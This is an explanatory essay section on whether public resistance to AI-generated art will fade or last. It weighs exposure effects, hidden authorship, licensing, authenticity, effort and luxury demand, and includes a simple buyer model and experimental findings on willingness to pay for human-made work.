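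## Theoretical arguments that resistance will fade or last

The history of earlier machines supports more than one forecast for AI art, and which is more likely depends largely on why people object to it. Those who expect resistance to fade argue that people will get used to AI works, will not know which works are AI-made, or will stop objecting once AI companies pay artists. Those who expect it to last argue that people value a human maker for reasons that better software cannot change. Both sides can be partly right, because sales of human work can fall steeply even if attitudes don't change.

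### Getting used to AI art

People tend to like something more after they have encountered it several times, even if they never noticed it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc, who made this mere-exposure effect famous, described it in *Mere Exposure* as robust across cultures and species. Many people now see AI pictures every day, so the effect should gradually reduce their dislike without anyone persuading them.

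The effect can extend to paintings. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2003 experiment in which James Cutting briefly showed students canonical and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, the lesser-known ones four times as often. Afterwards, these students preferred the lesser-known works more often than students who had not seen the paintings before.

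Meskin and colleagues' experiment gives the best reason to doubt that this will help AI art. They repeatedly showed people paintings by the respected Victorian artist John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, whose work many critics regard as kitsch. People came to like the Kinkades less, but not the Millais paintings. Exposure may therefore make people like good pictures more and bad ones less, in which case a flood of careless AI images would increase resistance. However, the evidence is limited to two painters. The researchers also considered Armen Eloyan's paintings as further examples of bad art but dropped them from the follow-up after growing to like them, and choosing examples that way makes the theory hard to refute.

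Zajonc suggested that repeated exposure increases liking because nothing unpleasant happens during it. For an illustrator who sees an AI picture and thinks of a lost client, the exposure is unpleasant. Repetition can also become tiresome, and in many experiments liking rises at first and then falls. By 2025 one of the Chinese painters told Meng and colleagues that AI works were everywhere and all felt "a bit too perfect", and that this became numbing after a while.

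Exposure experiments usually show people the same picture repeatedly, whereas someone scrolling through a feed sees a new AI picture each time. For resistance to fade this way, a liking for particular pictures would have to spread to AI art in general. Exposure might at least correct the assumption that AI images are typically abstract. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review, notes that people hold this assumption and raises the question of whether seeing newer images would change it. But people who learn that AI can produce convincing landscapes may still object that no person painted them.

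### Works of unknown origin

A street vendor in New York once took four hours to make his first sale, two Banksy canvases at $30 each. Each was worth at least $150,000, according to Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy*, but the buyers didn't know who the artist was, so his name added nothing to the price.

Dislike of AI art should also affect fewer of the works that people come across as the software improves. An AI label lowers ratings only if people see it and believe it, and people can seldom identify recent AI images by eye.

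Unlabelled AI works may even benefit from the preference for human art, since people tend to credit their favourites to a human. This benefit could shrink as people get to know the software. In Chen and colleagues' data, the average gap between favourites and other pictures was 22.1 points, but it was 18.0 among people who regularly generate or critique AI images and 7.4 among the 63 who described AI art as their job or greatest passion.

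The weakness of this argument is that people may later find out that AI made a work. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people lowered their rating of an image after learning that AI had made it. People who know they cannot identify AI work may also start to doubt all unlabelled work, including work by humans.

Proof of human origin becomes more valuable as undetectable AI art spreads. Suppose a buyer would pay $10 more for a print if she knew that a person had made it. If AI made 10% of unlabelled prints, she would pay only $9 more for one, because there would be a 90% chance that a person made it. A trustworthy certificate of human origin would then be worth $1 to her. If AI made 60%, she would pay only $4 more, and the certificate would be worth $6. Columbia Business School similarly suggests that human artists may be able to preserve their prices by clearly distinguishing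 their work from AI art.

But an artist who secretly uses AI can gain the same $6 by lying, so the temptation to cheat grows with the value of the certificate. Issuers would need to see drafts or a recording of the process. If buyers stopped trusting certificates, they would have to guess again. Laws that make companies label AI content, like the European Union's, help only as far as sellers obey them.

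### Paying the artists

If artists mainly object that AI companies trained models on their work without permission or payment, licences and royalties should resolve that objection, much as royalties met composers' demand for a share of record sales. There is apparently money to share, since *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) reports that naming an artist in a prompt makes people like the resulting image more and makes them willing to pay more for products that carry it.

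However, licensing does not bring back lost commissions or satisfy listeners who want singers to mean what they sing. It could even increase the competition artists face, because cautious companies might start buying AI pictures once the legal risk had gone. If payments were based on the artists named in prompts, most of the money would go to those who are already famous.

### Origin and achievement

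The leading argument for lasting resistance is that people care where a work came from as well as how it looks. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments using imaginary cases in which someone duplicated an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. They found that people value original art above a perfect copy mainly because the original is the result of a unique creative act and because the artist physically touched it.

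If people judge AI art by the creative act behind it and the artist's touch, a generated picture will lack both, however good it looks. But people also value novels, recordings and digital drawings, which reach their audience without the artist's touch. Of the two, only the creative act can explain a preference for human work in those forms, and AI-assisted work can involve a good deal of human creativity.

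The philosopher Denis Dutton went further in *Artistic Crimes*, arguing that concern for origin is part of the concept of art. In his example, Smith admires a dazzling recording of Liszt's piano studies until Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but Smith had been admiring what he thought the pianist's fingers had done. Dutton held that every artwork is in this sense a performance that people judge by what someone achieved. He thought a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement, even if it looks superb.

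Dutton's argument is compatible with people liking AI pictures. He compared a Schubert song with a pleasantly shaped piece of driftwood, which people can enjoy without admiring anyone for it. Someone could enjoy an AI landscape in the same way and hang it on the wall. This would fit the experiments in which an AI label lowered ratings of profundity much more than ratings of beauty.

He also accepted that technology changes what counts as an achievement. He wrote that once listeners know engineers change the speed of recordings, they may come to admire the engineering. By the same reasoning, audiences could learn to admire skilful work with AI if they knew what the person did, but they would find little to admire in a song made from a one-line request.

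The most serious objection is that the art world's concern for origin is a convention, and conventions change. Adler (2023), writing in the New York University Law Review, calls the art market's norm of authenticity "artificial" and often arbitrary. Attitudes to forgery have also changed greatly over time, according to The New York Review of Books. If people learned to care about authorship, they could stop, but they could also go on caring for centuries, just as they still accept banknotes, whose value is also a convention. Adler's argument is a reason to be less certain that resistance will last, but not a reason to expect it to fade soon.

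People's concern about a work's origin also has limits. Experiments in *The Mind in the Object* found that people value the human mind behind symbolic objects, but not behind functional or merely decorative ones. So they are more likely to want a human author for a funeral poem than a human artist for the picture on a cereal box.

### Effort as a sign of worth

People may also resist AI art because it seems too easy to make. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues showed people a poem, paintings, or medieval arms and armour, and varied how much effort they said the maker had put in. People rated the works more highly when they believed more effort had gone into them. If people use effort as a guide to quality, they will keep underrating pictures that AI makes in seconds, however good those pictures become.

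Dutton reports that Kendall Walton, another philosopher, applied the idea to an extreme case. If God is as powerful as people suppose, making the Grand Canyon is hardly an achievement, because it was "too easy to be impressive". Tourists still admire the canyon, so people can admire something that was easy to make, even if its maker deserves no praise.

The evidence for the effort theory is mixed. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication study of Kruger's work, published in 2023. The result for paintings held up, but the result for the poem failed in the first attempt and was mixed in the second.

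People can also be led to interpret effort differently. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some people to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. Only the first group saw hard work as a sign of quality. Someone who believes good art takes talent may even see long hours as a sign that the artist lacked it. AI companies could encourage that belief by presenting their users as people with ideas who no longer need to labour over them.

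### Human work as a luxury

When anyone can get a good picture for almost nothing, a picture that took a person a month becomes comparatively rare. If people want things that others cannot have, and artists' time remains limited, human work should become a status good, valued partly because few people can own it. The economist Alex Imas makes this argument most fully in *What will be scarce?* (April 2026).

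Imas bases it partly on an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Bids for human-made prints were 44% higher when only one copy existed than when there were many, but bids for AI-made prints were only 21% higher. Apparently people felt that AI could always produce another. If a human print and an AI print were each worth $100 in a large edition, a single copy of the human print would be worth $144 and a single copy of the AI print $121, so rarity alone would create a gap of $23.

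Imas also argues that as people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on things whose value depends on who provides them, such as live performance, teaching and craft. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will have more money left for these. Consistent with this, Christoph Fuchs and colleagues reported in 2015 that people find handmade products more attractive, partly because they imagine the maker put love into them.

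But a luxury market may support only a few artists. One reader who commented on Imas's essay *Someday we will all be artists* compared art with software, where the reader thought new tools had removed the middle of the profession. The reader expected more people to make art but fewer to win lasting recognition. Imas's own example of what AI cannot replace is a $6,500 ticket to see Taylor Swift, which offers little reassurance to less famous musicians.

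People are also more likely to say they would pay extra for human work than to do so. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents were willing to pay more for creative work made by a person. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), 40% of those in Abel's short-story experiment with Reed Johnson said they would pay less to read an AI story, but the AI label did not lower what readers actually offered.

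### Moral convictions

The psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes moral convictions from tastes and conventions. In her research, people who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong are less willing to go along with a majority or an authority. If some people object to AI art because they think it is theft, its spread is less likely to change their minds. This would fit Bara's finding that exhibitions and sales did not make AI pictures more acceptable to people who knew how the generator worked.

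However, people can hold a conviction without acting on it. Several of the Chinese painters still objected to AI over copyright but used it because their clients expected it. Someone who objects only to theft may also accept a model trained on licensed work.

It is unclear how many people hold such convictions about AI art. Skitka asks people how far an opinion reflects their core moral beliefs. Pew and Luminate did not ask this in their surveys about the painting and about music, so their results do not separate people who object on principle from people who find AI art dull.

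### A simple model of buyers

A simple model can separate attitudes from sales. Suppose each buyer chooses between a human-made print and an AI-made one. Let *h* be the extra value a buyer puts on human origin, and *a* the AI print's advantage in price and quality, measured on the same scale. The buyer chooses the human-made print when *h* exceeds *a*.

Suppose that *h* is spread evenly among buyers from 0 to 10. The share who choose the human print is then:

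(10 − *a*) / 10

When AI's advantage is 2, the 80% of buyers with an *h* above 2 choose the human print. If AI prints improve and get cheaper until the advantage is 7, that share falls to 30%. Someone who looked only at sales would conclude that resistance had collapsed, but nobody's *h* has changed. The average is still 5, and a poll asking people how much they value human origin would get the same answers as before.

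Attitudes can change as well. In the table below, the middle column repeats the example, the column to its left halves everyone's *h*, and the column to its right raises it by 40%:

| AI's advantage | *h* from 0 to 5 | *h* from 0 to 10 | *h* from 0 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% buy human | 80% buy human | 86% buy human |
| 7 | 0% buy human | 30% buy human | 50% buy human |

Sales of human-made art can fall even while resistance to AI grows. For example, if resistance grew by 40% while AI's advantage rose from 2 to 7, the human share would still fall from 80% to 50%.

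The even spread is only a convenient assumption. Judging by Pew's poll, many people do not care at all who made a picture. If half of buyers had an *h* of 0 and the rest were spread evenly from 0 to 10, human work would lose half the market as soon as AI had any advantage. Human work's share would be 40% at an advantage of 2 and 15% at an advantage of 7.

The stock-image site gives a rough idea of how large AI's advantage can be. Goldberg's 2026 estimates imply that for every 100 images the site would have sold without AI, it sold 182 after it began accepting AI images. Of those, 72, or about 40%, involved no AI. In the original example, that share corresponds to an advantage of 6. The real advantage may have been smaller, because customers who need pictures for brochures probably care less than art collectors do about how an image was made.

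### How a smaller human market can survive

Some human artists can still make a living if their share of a market falls to 30%. Suppose 10,000 people each buy one print a year, and a printmaker needs 100 sales to earn a living. When the human share falls from 80% to 30%, the number of printmakers the market can support falls from 80 to 30. The other 50 have to find other work, but printmaking survives as a profession.

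Art forms that need a large audience are more vulnerable. If an orchestra needed 5,000 listeners and its audience in the same town fell from 8,000 to 3,000, it would close even though 3,000 people still preferred it to AI music. Hand-drawn animated films face a similar difficulty, since hundreds of people may have to draw for years before anyone buys a ticket. So even if the public felt the same way about AI in painting and in film, there could still be many human painters but few human film crews.

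The remaining artists may not be able to charge luxury prices either. If human printmakers raise their prices by one unit, AI's advantage also grows by one. They lose one customer in eight when the advantage goes from 2 to 3, but one in three when it goes from 7 to 8. To charge much more, they would need some buyers whose *h* is far above 10. Collectors of famous artists may be such buyers, but an unknown illustrator may never find one.

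Some people will make art whether or not anyone pays them. In *A note on the threat to art from AI*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) writes that he was at first comforted by the thought that art will survive because its value lies partly in the process of making it. Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* came out of a life and a struggle, and a generated picture does not. This argument supports the survival of art better than the survival of artists' incomes. Bertram also recalls a passage in which Marx contrasts Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost* because it was in his nature, with a writer who turns out books for a publisher. AI is a much greater threat to the second kind of writer.

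### Testing the model with real money

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a small market that comes close to measuring *h* and *a* separately. Across three studies, they recruited 1,025 Americans to design or buy simple computer games. Human designers improved a plain black-and-white game by giving three rounds of instructions to an AI program that wrote the code. AI designed other games alone and could not test or revise them.

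Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. A random draw set the price, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Some buyers knew who had designed each game and others did not:

| What buyers knew | How much more they would pay for AI-designed games |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the designer | 6.8 cents |
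| Whether a person or AI had designed the game | 6.0 cents |

In the model's terms, AI's advantage *a* was 6.8 cents. Telling buyers about the designer reduced it by only 0.8 cents, an estimate of the average *h*. Buyers had noticed the information, since they correctly recalled the designer for 92.8% of games. Those without the information could not tell human designs from AI ones. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help human designs either, which suggests that fair pay may not change what people buy.

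However, the estimate of *h* is imprecise. Conlon and Schwardmann report a p-value of 0.79 for the difference between the two groups, which implies a margin of error of about 6 cents. The true average could be zero, or it could be nearly 7 cents, which would cancel AI's whole advantage.

Human origin also had little chance to affect buyers' choices in these games. The designers were strangers, buyers played for only a minute or so, and AI wrote the code for every game, so the choice was between AI-assisted work and AI art. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books, and say that familiarity with a particular maker might increase the preference for human work.

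### What people have forecast

Artists' own expectations may be a poor guide to what buyers prefer. Before reading AI's idea for a game, the amateur designers in this experiment predicted that buyers would pay 9 cents more for their games than for AI's. The 180 professionals, who included game developers and graphic designers, predicted 17 cents more. Both groups reversed their predictions once they read the AI's idea, and buyers did prefer the AI games.

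Imas forecasts in his April 2026 essay that spending in rich countries will shift towards work whose value depends on a human provider, including the arts. He does not claim that workers as a whole will receive a larger share of income, and he is less optimistic about developing countries. In *Someday we will all be artists*, he predicts that artists will use AI without being replaced by it, and he suggests that most people may eventually do work that would count as art or craft today. In the model's terms, he expects rising incomes to increase *h*. His forecast could come true for concerts and portraits while AI takes over advertising music and stock illustration, where the audience seldom knows who the artist is.

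In *The Future of Art?* (2026), the digital culture theorist Lev Manovich suggests that making art may have served its purpose in human evolution and could gradually fade from our lives as AI does it as well or better. His forecast is about people who make art rather than their audiences, and it seems less likely than a fall in artists' incomes, because people still play chess and knit jumpers although machines play chess better and knit faster.

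Forecasters have misjudged the value of originals before. In 1935 the critic Walter Benjamin argued that mechanical reproduction was destroying the aura of a work of art, yet collectors still pay far more for an original than for a perfect copy.

Justin Berg, who ran the 16 writing experiments with Raj and Seamans, told Michigan Ross that the penalty for AI writing was "incredibly 'sticky'". But the three researchers tried to reduce it only within a single session, and they leave open whether it will persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common.
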